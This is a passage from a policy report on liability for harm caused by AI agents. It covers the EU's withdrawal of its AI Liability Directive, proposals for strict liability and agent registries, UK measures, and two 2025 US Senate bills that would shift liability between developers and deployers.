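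On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports, and said it would consider a new proposal or a different approach.

People involved gave other explanations for the withdrawal. Supporters in the Parliament blamed pressure from the technology industry, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, while a Commission official cited difficulties with the proposal itself. The announcement also came after US Vice President JD Vance criticized EU regulation at a summit in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog, American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the proposal's prospects were already poor.

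The official reason is believable because even the Parliament was divided. In September 2024, its research service recommended a broader directive with strict liability, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. But its internal market committee considered the directive "premature and unnecessary", according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

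Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her criticism is fair, since the directive left so much to national law, but withdrawing it leaves even more. Bertolini expects fragmentation either way and considers the unamended draft worse than no directive, because it would have obstructed a better law later.

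### Other proposals

Bertolini would prefer to replace it with strict liability for high-risk AI, or, as second best, a more precise fault-based rule. Either would cover the agent that screens job applicants but not the refund agent. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every agent to identified people or companies who are accountable for it. They warn that strict liability for deployers could discourage companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage the risk or insure against it. A victim could use the register to find out whom to sue, but it would not determine how much of the loss the lab should bear.

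Britain has made less ambitious proposals. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how the law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft statement about liability for AI harm in England and Wales. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which brings it partly under financial regulation. Reed and colleagues expect major AI providers to receive this status. A designated lab would have to test its resilience and report on it every year, but designation would not require it to compensate a bank's customers.

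Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, provided the developers publish specified information about it. Professionals would learn more about the tool, but developers would have less reason to fix a fault that harms each user only slightly. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers under federal product liability law. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. That would give a lab a strong reason to fix its model, but a deployer that had only been careless in setting permissions might escape liability unless a court also treated it as a developer. Either bill will lapse in January 2027, when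 a new Congress begins, if it has not passed by then.
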